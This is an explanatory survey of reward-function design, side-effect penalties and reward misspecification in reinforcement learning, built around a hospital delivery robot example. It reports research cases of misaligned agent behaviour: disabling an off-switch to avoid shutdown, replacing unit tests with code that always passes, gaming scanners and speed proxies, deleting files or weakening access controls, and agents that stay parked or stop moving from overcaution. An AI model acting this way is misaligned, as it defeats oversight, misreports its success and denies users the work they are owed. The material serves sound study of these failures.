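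One can also go to the extreme and judge a policy by its worst possible outcome. Peng and colleagues consider this too conservative for most purposes, and it would keep the hospital robot parked, since every route has some chance of a collision. It makes more sense when the trouble has a known bound. Andam and colleagues consider sensor readings that an adversary can shift by up to a fixed amount at every step, and maximize the ordinary return while keeping the return under the worst such disturbance above a floor. They bound the gap between the two returns by

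2 × max|R| ÷ (1 − γ)² × D

where max|R| is the largest reward or penalty for a step, and D is the average distance between what the policy does with true readings and with disturbed ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000 × D. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no gap can exceed 200, and the bound is informative only if D is below 0.01.

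### Why the cost so far belongs in the state

Suppose a trip counts as a failure when the jolts to the medicines add up to more than 3. Near the end, the robot can take a smooth ramp or a shorter one that adds a jolt of 2. The shorter ramp causes a failure if the total so far is 2, but not if it is 0. A robot that observes only its position can't tell these cases apart.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, therefore add the running total to the state. The agent receives no penalty while the total is within the limit. On the step that takes the total over the limit, the penalty is λ times the whole total, and on each later step it is λ times that step's cost. Jolts of 2, 1, 4 and 1 give running totals of 2, 3, 7 and 8, so the penalties are 0, 0, 7λ and λ. These add up to 8λ, so a trip that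 breaks the limit is penalized for all its jolts, including those that came before the total went over.

Small changes to this scheme control different risks. Giving every failed trip the same penalty controls the probability of failure. Penalizing only the excess, by 4λ and then λ in the example, controls the expected excess. Jiang and colleagues call the second version CVaR, but it measures the excess over a fixed limit, whereas the usual CVaR averages the worst fixed share of outcomes.

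Jiang and colleagues also prove that a large enough λ guarantees a cap on the probability of failure. The argument is simplest when each failed trip carries a fixed penalty λ. Let V be the best average return when failures carry no penalty, and V₀ the best return of a policy that never fails. A policy that fails on more than a share δ of its trips has an average return below V − λδ, so it can't be optimal once λ is at least (V − V₀) ÷ δ. For the robot, with collisions as failures and δ at 0.5%, this gives 9 ÷ 0.005 = 1,800. Any penalty above 105.3 would have been enough, so this bound is much higher than necessary. In their training program, they lower λ by 5% whenever the highest total cost of recent runs stays within the limit.

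Variance and CVaR also require tracking the running total, because the effect of a further cost on the score depends on what came before. Exponential utility is an exception if the returns are undiscounted. Because e^(a+b) equals e^a × e^b, the past multiplies the score of every option by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. For the other measures, tracking the total makes the learning problem larger. If the total can take 50 values, a program that keeps a table of states needs 50 times as many entries.

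Requiring near-certain safety also makes a Lagrange multiplier that has grown too large slow to correct. When Peng and colleagues require 99.9% of runs to be safe, a policy that is always safe beats the target by only 0.001. The multiplier therefore falls very slowly, and the policy stays overcautious in the meantime. To limit this, they slow or stop the multiplier's growth while violations are large.

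### Harm that discounting hides

A designer can choose a sensible penalty and a sensible risk measure and still lose most of the effect to the discount factor. Knox recommends calculating how far ahead a reward has to be before only a tenth of its weight is left. The answer is the length of a step times ln 0.1 ÷ ln γ. For a self-driving car that acts every 0.1 seconds:

| Discount factor | Time until a tenth of the weight is left |
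|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds |
| 0.99 | 23 seconds |
| 0.999 | 230 seconds |

With a factor of 0.99, a hundredth is left after 46 seconds and a thousandth after 69.

Suppose the hospital robot also acts ten times a second, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, and reaches the crowded part of the waiting room 23 seconds after the junction. A collision penalty of 200 then counts as only about 20 when the robot chooses its route at the junction. Taking the mean of the worst 5% of discounted returns doesn't correct this, because the penalty has already been discounted in each return. Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing each penalty by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor and t is the number of steps so far, so that late violations count as much as early ones.

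A designer can define the task without discounting, which is closer to how people judge outcomes, but the learning algorithm usually has its own discount factor. In the deep reinforcement learning papers Knox has seen, this factor is at most 0.999 and usually at most 0.99, so the robot may still learn as if outcomes a minute away hardly mattered. Some programs also clip rewards to a fixed range. If the designer sets a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving, and the program clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the penalty for a collision becomes only as large as the reward for arriving.

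Harm that appears after the run ends has no weight, whatever the discount factor. For example, the robot might let a medicine get too warm, and the patient might suffer the next morning. To account for that harm, the designer has to penalize something measurable during the trip, such as the tray's temperature.

### A general penalty for side effects

All these measures work only if someone has written a cost function for the harm. The hospital robot could also scratch floors, unplug equipment or block a door with a linen trolley, and no designer will think of every harm. Researchers have therefore looked for a single penalty that covers disruptions of all kinds.

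Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such penalties into two choices. One is a *baseline*, the state with which to compare the world. The other is a measure d of how far the current state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives

reward for the task − β × d(current state; baseline state)

where β is now a penalty weight. The penalty applies to intended effects too. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward to outweigh it where a change is necessary, as with breaking eggs for an omelette, but not where the agent could walk around a vase at the cost of a few steps.

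An obvious measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. It fails because, after one irreversible step, the penalty is already at its maximum, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves, where N is the number of steps from x to y. If the agent can never get to y, it is 0. Then:

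d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| states y. Suppose there are 1,000 states, all reachable, and the linen trolley is somewhere other than behind the door in 300 of them. If the robot permanently wedges the trolley behind the door, those 300 states become unreachable and, with γ = 1, the penalty is 0.3. If it also breaks a lamp, more states become unreachable and the penalty rises.

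*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could still get under that reward after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the new reward is:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

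The reasoning is that breaking equipment makes most goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers failed to write down. By preserving its ability to pursue random goals, the agent keeps the correct goal achievable until somebody can fix the reward.

Turner and colleagues' formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses because a robot that is about to be switched off can gain a great deal of ability by disabling the switch. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

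### Undoing good effects and preventing other people's changes

A side-effect penalty with a badly chosen baseline can be worse than no penalty. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty covers every change since then, including changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a customer. They scored agents on a scale from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour. An agent without a penalty mostly left the dish alone and scored 0.8. With relative reachability or attainable utility penalties measured from the starting state, agents scored 0. They took the dish off the belt because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change.

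Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted removes this problem but creates another. In a second grid world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Most of the penalties that used this baseline led agents to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An agent without a penalty scored 0.98.

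The same arithmetic applies to a hospital robot that earns a reward of 10 for delivering a tray of medicine. Suppose the delivered tray counts as a deviation, with a penalty of 0.2 per step, and 100 steps of the shift remain. Leaving the tray on the ward adds a penalty of 20. Carrying it back to the pharmacy takes 20 steps, each with a penalty of 0.05 for time and 0.2 for the deviation, for a total of 5, so the robot scores highest by delivering the medicine and then taking it back.

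*Stepwise inaction* avoids both problems by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But comparing outcomes only one step later misses delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on a belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. To catch such effects, the program has to simulate the results of acting and of doing nothing further into the future and compare them there.

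With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility gave near-optimal behaviour in the sushi and vase worlds and in a third, where the agent had to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. But Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each world, using the score that represents the designer's true wishes. A designer who could calculate that score for a real hospital could train the agent on it directly, without a side-effect penalty.

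Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP in five small grid worlds, using 30 random auxiliary rewards:

| Method | Doesn't trap the crate | Doesn't hit the person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Doesn't undo the rescue | Doesn't block the pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, full inaction | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP, starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
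| AUP, full inaction | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, stepwise, without a model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, stepwise, with a perfect model | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only the version with a perfect model of its world passed every test. The version without a model compares only a single step, so its penalty for disabling the off-switch is very small. With γ = 0.996 and a reward of 1 for every step that the agent stays on, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and disabling it a step later is worth 249. The penalty is based on that difference of 1, although the real choice is between 250 and being switched off.

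Five auxiliary rewards were enough in the crate world, which supports the idea that whatever harms one goal tends to harm many. The penalty weight, λ, still has to be chosen carefully. Reaching the goal ends the run and removes all auxiliary returns, so the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing and never finishes if λ is above 1.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a harder test. The agent moves around a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on its eight neighbours. It earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red ones. There are also fragile green patterns nearby, which don't affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

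Wainwright and Eckersley tried penalizing agents for every cell that differed from its starting state. In levels that stay still by themselves, a penalty weight of 1 gave the best compromise, though agents still did a lot of damage. With larger weights, they tended to do nothing. In levels with *spawners*, which keep producing new cells at random, the penalty encouraged agents to destroy the spawners, which is another case of an agent preventing changes it didn't cause.

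*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. A neural network produced this reward from the agent's random wandering, without any information about green cells.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy levels | 28% | higher |
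| Remove patterns | about 75% | about equal |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

Agents penalized for differences from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in the three tasks without spawners, but they earned less reward. With spawners, they usually earned none. AUP allows reversible changes, such as moving a crate that the agent can move back, which gives the agent more freedom to work.

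These are the most encouraging results for a general penalty, and Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on the easy levels before using them elsewhere. However, the main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on. In separate trials on the easy levels, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although agents trained with AUP still caused fewer than agents trained without a penalty. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards also worked worse than using one, the opposite of what happened in the small grid worlds, and Turner and colleagues did not determine why. When the penalty weight was too high, the agent stopped moving.

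### Where "doing nothing" is no guide

The stepwise inaction baseline assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a driver who does nothing has let go of the wheel. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, doing nothing always ends in a crash. Any coffee on board would spill in that crash anyway, so an agent that spills it while driving incurs no penalty. Continuing to follow the road would be a better default, but then someone would have to define a safe default for each task, and the penalty would no longer be general.

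Reversibility is also only a rough guide to harm. If the robot wakes a patient, she will eventually fall asleep again, so relative reachability without discounting assigns no penalty to waking her, although the head nurse would. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value and learning the weights from human feedback, but this brings back some of the work that a general penalty was supposed to avoid.

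Recent work keeps the penalty but changes how designers set its size. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary returns in AUP with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs. It uses conformal methods, statistical techniques for setting thresholds with guaranteed error rates, to bound the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Somebody still has to recognize undesirable outcomes after they happen, but that is easier than listing them all in advance.

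Side effects have become a practical problem for language models that operate computers. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for runs in which a coding agent completes an innocent task but does damage along the way, for instance by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. A penalty on lost reachability would probably miss the weakened controls, because weakening them makes more states reachable without cutting any off.

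*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous instructions produced the highest rates, but tasks with clear instructions and a built-in trap still averaged 8.4%. The benchmark compares each run with what the user authorized, not with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This avoids the problems with baselines, but it requires specifying for every task what the agent may and may not change.

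## Testing a reward function before and during training

A designer who has chosen a reward function's terms and weights can find many mistakes before training anything. Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks to find such mistakes and applied them to published reward functions for self-driving cars. Some checks look for common faults, such as hints that change which behavior is optimal, missing outcomes and overlapping terms. Others compare the reward function's ranking with a person's, or examine what an agent does after learning from it.

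### Trips with an obvious order

The easiest check is to compare the returns of two trajectories that anyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination. Of the ten driving rewards they had examined closely, nine were described in enough detail to calculate both returns. Seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. They did not calculate returns for the nine papers in their survey that they had not examined closely, but after reading them they expected a similar proportion.

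Because the agent maximizes total reward, accumulated rewards for progress can outweigh a collision penalty that looks large next to the reward for a single step. In an example from Knox's slides, a car gets 1 for each stretch of road it covers and loses 1 if it crashes. Driving four stretches and then crashing returns 3, while staying parked returns 0. One published reward in the slides, by Min and colleagues, deducts 10 for a collision and gives (v − 40) ÷ 40 at each step, where v is the speed, between 40 and 80 km/h. At 80 km/h the car gets 1 per step, so eleven steps at that speed outweigh a collision. Another, by Wang and colleagues, deducts 50 for a collision and also 50 for running out of time.

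The hospital robot's reward function passes this check even with a collision penalty of 10, because a trip with a collision returns −1 by the short cut and −3 by the long route, both less than the 0 for staying parked. But the robot still crosses the waiting room every time with that penalty, so the check catches only large errors.

A designer comparing more than a few trajectories needs a numerical score, such as the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* from Muslimani and colleagues. A person ranks a set of trajectories or lotteries, and the designer ranks the same set by expected return. If the two rankings agree on P pairs and disagree on Q, with no ties, the coefficient is (P − Q) ÷ (P + Q). In the car example, the three trajectories with returns of 10, 0 and −50 and the lottery with a 10% chance of a crash form six pairs. The reward function agrees with most people on five of them, so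 its coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ (5 + 1) = 0.67.

In the remaining pair, the reward function ranks a one-in-ten chance of a crash above staying parked. A reward function whose only mistake was to rank staying parked above a safe drive would also score 0.67, but nobody would get hurt. The coefficient counts every pair equally, so a designer has to look at which pairs are wrong as well as how many.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who had to choose between ready-made reward functions for a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty. When participants saw only the functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. The figure was 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. But the "expert" ranking came from the game's own scoring rule, and the study didn't count the time a person would need to produce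 one. The results show that the coefficient helps people who already have a good ranking to compare against.

The number of comparisons needed depends on the task. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 trajectories closely tracked scores based on 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which studied reward functions for a racing game, found that the coefficient reliably predicted preferences between trained agents only once the dataset reached a certain size. Its main experiments collected 10 preferences per round over at most four rounds, probably too few for the coefficient to help much. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), when participants used the coefficient while tuning a reward function, their agents succeeded more often and they reported a 30% lower workload, but they still went through 40 iterations.

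### How much risk the numbers accept

A reward function that ranks a crash below staying parked may still accept far too high a chance of one. To measure this, a designer can look for the *indifference point*, the probability of success p at which a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the safe option. For the car with returns of 10, 0 and −50:

p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−50) = 0, so p = 5/6, or one crash in six trips

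Knox and colleagues convert the result into a figure that one can compare with real drivers:

kilometres per collision = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

The 5 counts the complete trips, and the 0.5 counts the half trip that ends in a crash. On a 10 km route, this gives (5 + 0.5) × 10 = 55 km per crash, and few people would let a car onto the road if it crashed that often.

Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States crashes. Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often and still be rated acceptable. The estimate is rough because it multiplies the age group's rate of police-reported collisions by 37 to allow for alcohol. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, so it should not be judged by road standards. Police reports also miss minor bumps that a simulator would count,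 but that could hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

Realistic safety standards require large penalties. If the public wanted at least 100,000 km between crashes on the same 10 km route, the designer would have to lower the return of a crash from −50 to about −100,000.

Such a penalty could keep a half-trained car parked, so Knox and colleagues suggest phasing collision penalties in. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, but they reject leniency in the task reward itself. A penalty that discourages crashes without stopping the car has to rise as the car improves, but the risk that people will accept doesn't depend on the car's progress. This is a good reason to write the full penalty into the task, even if training begins with a smaller one.

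A designer can use the indifference point to choose among collision penalties that give the hospital robot the same routes. Any collision penalty c between 500 and 7,000 sends the robot by the long route at all hours, as the head nurse wants. Suppose she would rather have no robot than one that hits somebody more than once in 500 trips. A trip by the long route is worth 7 before collisions are counted, so she is indifferent when c ÷ 500 = 7, or c = 3,500. With c = 200, the robot would keep delivering even if it hit someone on one trip in 29.

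But a penalty of 3,500 also means that the robot should take 70,000 extra steps, or more than 19 hours, to avoid one collision. If the nurse finds that absurd, the 10 points for a delivery may be too high. With c = 200 and 3.4 points for a delivery, the long route would be worth 0.4 points before subtracting the expected collision penalty, and she would again be indifferent at one collision in 500 trips. An indifference point can show that the numbers are inconsistent, but the designer has to ask further questions to find out which one is wrong.

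### What the software does to the numbers

The agent doesn't always learn from the reward function that the designer wrote. If the training program clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the robot's reward for a delivery falls from 10 to 1 and its collision penalty from 200 to 1, while the penalty per step stays at 0.05. The long route is then worth 1 − 3 − 0.001 = −2.001 and the short cut 1 − 1 − 0.02 = −0.02, so the robot does best to stay parked. A designer can catch this problem by repeating the earlier checks on the clipped rewards, and can avoid it by dividing all the rewards by 200 before they reach the program, which keeps their proportions.

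Programs also differ in how they treat the end of a run. Engineers often cut long runs short for convenience, and Knox advises adding an estimate of the reward still to come when they do. The program should count future reward as zero only if the task has actually ended. If it does so when a run is cut off with a robot halfway down a corridor, the robot learns to expect no reward from going further.

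The discount factor, the length of a step and the rules for ending a run can change which behaviour is best. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten papers on driving, and only one fully described all of these along with its reward function. They had to get the missing details for the other nine from the researchers who wrote them. They treat such gaps as a warning sign, because designers who leave these details out may not have thought about them much.

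### Plotting two returns

During training, engineers usually watch a graph of the average return. If the reward contains hints, a single curve can mislead them. Knox recommends putting the hints in a separate function and plotting the return with and without them.

For the robot that goes back and forth to collect a bonus for every step towards the ward, the return with hints would climb during training while the return without hints stayed at 0. An engineer who plotted only the return with hints would think training was going well.

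The two curves also help locate other faults. If both stay flat, the agent isn't learning. If both rise but people dislike what the agent does, the task reward itself is probably wrong. Rare harms need a separate count, because a few of them can greatly change an average. With c = 200, the average return over a hundred trips by the long route is 7 if there is no collision and 5 if there is one, the same as the expected return of the short cut.

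### Looking for loopholes

Some faults in a reward function appear only once an agent has learned to exploit them. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent raises the specified reward through behaviour its designers did not want. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies that the agent is at fault, when it has correctly optimized a flawed function.

In the best-known case, which OpenAI described in 2016, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. The forum post *Reward Function Design* gives a more current example, in which an agent earns a reward when its code passes unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works. The agent can also earn the reward by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

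Some loopholes are easy to spot, such as one that sends a boat in circles, but many only make the results a little worse. For these, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory with the suspicious behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the worse trajectory has the higher return, there is probably a loophole.

Suppose the hospital robot gets its 10 points whenever a scanner on the ward registers a tray. A nurse notices that the robot sometimes takes the tray out and puts it back. Doing this once takes four steps and loses 0.2 points, but the second scan adds 10, so the return from a trip by the long route rises from 7 to 16.8. The designer should change the reward function to give the points only once per tray. If the extra handling had lowered the return, the reward function would have been fine on this point, and the robot would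 not have finished learning.

Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the published driving rewards. They suspect designers had already noticed agents exploiting such loopholes and changed the reward until the behaviour stopped.

### Tuning the reward until the agent behaves

Designers usually develop reward functions by trial and error. They write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward, repeating this until the agent behaves as intended. Eight groups of driving researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used some version of this process. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

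A trained agent's behaviour depends not only on its reward but also on the learning algorithm, the settings, the length of training and the test environment. A designer who tunes the reward until the behaviour looks right may have found values that work only with that combination.

Suppose the robot's designer stops each test run early, when the robot still hits someone on 10% of trips by the long route and 30% by the short cut. With c = 200, both routes lose points, so the robot stays parked. The designer lowers c to 50. The long route is now worth 2 and the short cut −6, so the robot makes its deliveries by the long route, as the nurse wanted. The designer keeps c = 50 and trains the final version for much longer. Once its collision rates have fallen to 0.1% on the long route and 2% on the short cut, the short cut scores higher, and the robot starts crossing the waiting room.

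Tuning also makes comparisons between learning algorithms unreliable, since the reward function will tend to suit the algorithm the designer used while tuning it. If researchers then remove one component of that algorithm and performance drops, they can't tell whether the component was useful in itself or the drop occurred only because the designer had tuned the reward with it in place.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. Designers may tune hints that they keep separate from the task reward, because hints are part of the method for solving the task. They may also change the task reward when they learn something about what they want by observing an agent's behaviour. The head nurse's objection to the short cut at night is a good reason to revise a reward function, but a robot's failure to leave the pharmacy after a short training run is a poor one.

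### Thirty people and four numbers

Booth and colleagues used a version of the Hungry Thirsty task to see how much harm trial-and-error reward design does. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls in between. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

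A reward function for this game assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A function that gives 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise matches the score exactly.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, ranked the functions by how well the agents did during training, and then repeated this with other settings. The ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 was almost uncorrelated with the ranking at 0.8 (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). Changing the learning algorithm had similar effects on a smaller set of 107 functions. With one of these functions, agents averaged 232,055 well-fed steps over 5,000 games using one common algorithm and 107 steps using another. Each score averages only ten agents, so noise may account for part of the disagreement, but some of the most extreme differences remained when the researchers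 trained many more agents.

The researchers then gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and offered a $10 bonus to those whose agents ranked in the top ten. The participants came from four American research universities, and most were doctoral students. The researchers call them experts, though an in-depth course was enough to qualify. The first 12 struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the remaining 18 got a four-by-four grid.

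The researchers checked whether each reward function specified the task correctly by calculating a near-optimal policy for it and testing whether that policy scored as well as one based on the true score. Of the 30 functions, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed on the hardest layout, where food and water were as far apart as possible. The other 53% of participants had written a function that failed there. Some may never have seen that layout, because the layout changed at random whenever a participant trained a new agent, and participants tried only about four reward functions on average.

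One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave that state a reward of 1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35, and being both got −1. The ranking is sensible, but the policy that earns the most reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 on most steps. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way, and then it loses 1 per step until it returns to the water.

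Most participants (83%) weighed conditions like this one at a time, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. Nearly all participants (97%) added hints, even though every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants overfitted their reward functions. This means 15 of the 22 people who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked on the easiest layout. Those 15 had discarded a function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition of overfitting is generous, since a lead of four steps per 200-step game was enough. The researchers also didn't run the comparison with the participants' own algorithms and settings, so the final choice may not have been the best one even with those. Some of the losses were much larger. One participant dropped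 a function that averaged 138,092 well-fed steps with a standard algorithm for one that averaged 1,031.

The 53% result is therefore more informative, although it comes from a single game. Real tasks rarely have a known true score to check against, so similar mistakes would be harder to detect.

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about people with no training in AI. Their participants specified a desired behaviour about as accurately with rewards as with goals (descriptions of the end state), although they strongly preferred goals. But similar accuracy doesn't show that they did well with either method. The tasks also involved no chance events, such as the sudden thirst that makes Hungry Thirsty difficult.

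Their definitions suggest that a designer who has confirmed that the wanted behaviour earns the highest return should also check which other behaviours earn as much. They count a reward function as correct for a target behaviour if no other behaviour earns a higher return, so a function that gives zero reward for everything is correct for any target. They call such a function *underspecified*.

### Trips outside the test set

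Suppose the designer records 1,000 ordinary deliveries, all from before the robot discovered the trick with the scanner. The nurse ranks them, and the reward function orders every pair the same way she does. It gets a perfect score of 1 but still rewards the robot for taking trays out and putting them back. Training pushes the robot toward trips with unusually high returns, and the recorded trips may include nothing like them.

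*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* examines this problem for reward functions fitted to data. Such a function can have a low error on the data and still produce a policy with high *regret*, meaning that its true return falls far short of the best possible. This happens mainly because training takes the agent into situations that were rare in the data. A sufficiently low error rules out high regret, but an error that looks low may not be low enough. A handwritten function that someone has checked against a sample of trips has the same weakness. Muslimani and colleagues recommend sampling varied behaviour, for instance from agents partly trained on different reward functions. A designer can also add trips by the newest agent to the set after each round of training, which would have shown the nurse the scanner trick.

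Her ranking can be wrong as well. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, report that people's feedback can reflect mistaken beliefs about how an environment works as well as what they want. If the nurse prefers the long route because she wrongly thinks the service corridors are always empty, a designer who matches the reward to her choice builds her mistake into the reward. It is safer to ask her how much delay she would accept to avoid a collision, and to measure the collision rates separately. A patient waiting for pain relief might still give a different answer.

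## Why a fixed function falls short of what people value

A head nurse and a patient waiting for pain relief could check a hospital robot's reward function equally carefully and still disagree about whether it is right. Even one person's priorities depend on what the robot is carrying that day. Some of these difficulties arise because someone has to write the function by hand, some because it then stays fixed, and some because it returns a single number. A change that removes one difficulty may not remove the others.

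### Outcomes the function leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when omitting outcomes from a reward function makes people worse off. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. A utility function U gives the value of every state. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

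The designer gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The proxy increases whenever one of those J attributes increases, and the robot raises the proxy as high as it can.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends posts on a social network. The four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose those two start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each:

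| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the utility rise together, so early results look good. Once all four attributes reach 5, every further gain in the proxy lowers the utility.

The attributes left out of the proxy end up at their floor. If well-being is still above its floor, the system can raise the proxy by lowering well-being a little and putting the freed resources into revenue. The proxy therefore can't be at its maximum while well-being is above its floor.

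A stronger theorem describes when the loss has no limit. It requires that, for every level of utility, however low, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. One state in that set then has the highest proxy value. From there, the robot can raise the proxy value further by trading a little of an unnamed attribute for a little of a named one, as long as the unnamed attribute's floor is low enough to leave room. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state in the set, so it must lie outside the set, where utility is below the chosen level. A robot that maximizes the proxy therefore also ends up below that level.

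The set is closed and bounded if going too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or unwanted. This is true, for example, when each additional unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it takes than the one before. This condition fails if people would always trade one unit of quiet for one more unit of speed. In that case, an incomplete proxy does not necessarily hurt them.

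One objection is that real floors are often not very low. In the example, pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so utility falls no lower than 14.1. The theorem also assumes that the proxy never stops rising. If a hospital rewards its robot only for the 40 trays it needs each day, the robot gains nothing by trading quiet for further deliveries, though it still gains by trading quiet for saved steps.

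Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every attribute the proxy leaves out at its original level, so that a gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Side-effect penalties attempt this, but they have the problems already described. The second is for people to keep changing the proxy while the robot works. Small enough steps are certain to help if the robot wastes nothing and the designer always names the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they take. In the example, the designer would name revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, and then stop. If the robot might waste resources, the only instruction with a guarantee is to switch it off immediately.

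Using both remedies makes the process converge on the best possible state, given some conditions on the shape of the utility and the constraint. But the designer then has to know at every moment how much community well-being matters compared with revenue, and well-being was left out of the proxy because it is hard to measure.

### Larger networks and worse results

The theorem doesn't show how far an actual training program will optimize a proxy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this with the methods of the time in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They chose a true reward for each of four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and wrote nine flawed proxies in all. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxies, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

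With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and with four of those five it fell suddenly. In one traffic task, the program controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true reward was based on commuting time, and the proxy on average speed. Small networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The average speed rose because the many cars on the highway kept moving fast, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck there.

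The type of mistake in a proxy seems to affect whether larger networks lower the true reward. The true reward fell as networks grew for four of the five proxies that measured a different quantity or covered only part of the road, but for only one of the four that had the right quantities and the wrong weights. Nine cases are too few to be sure of this pattern. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy with the wrong weights also eventually lowered the true reward, although using larger networks did not.

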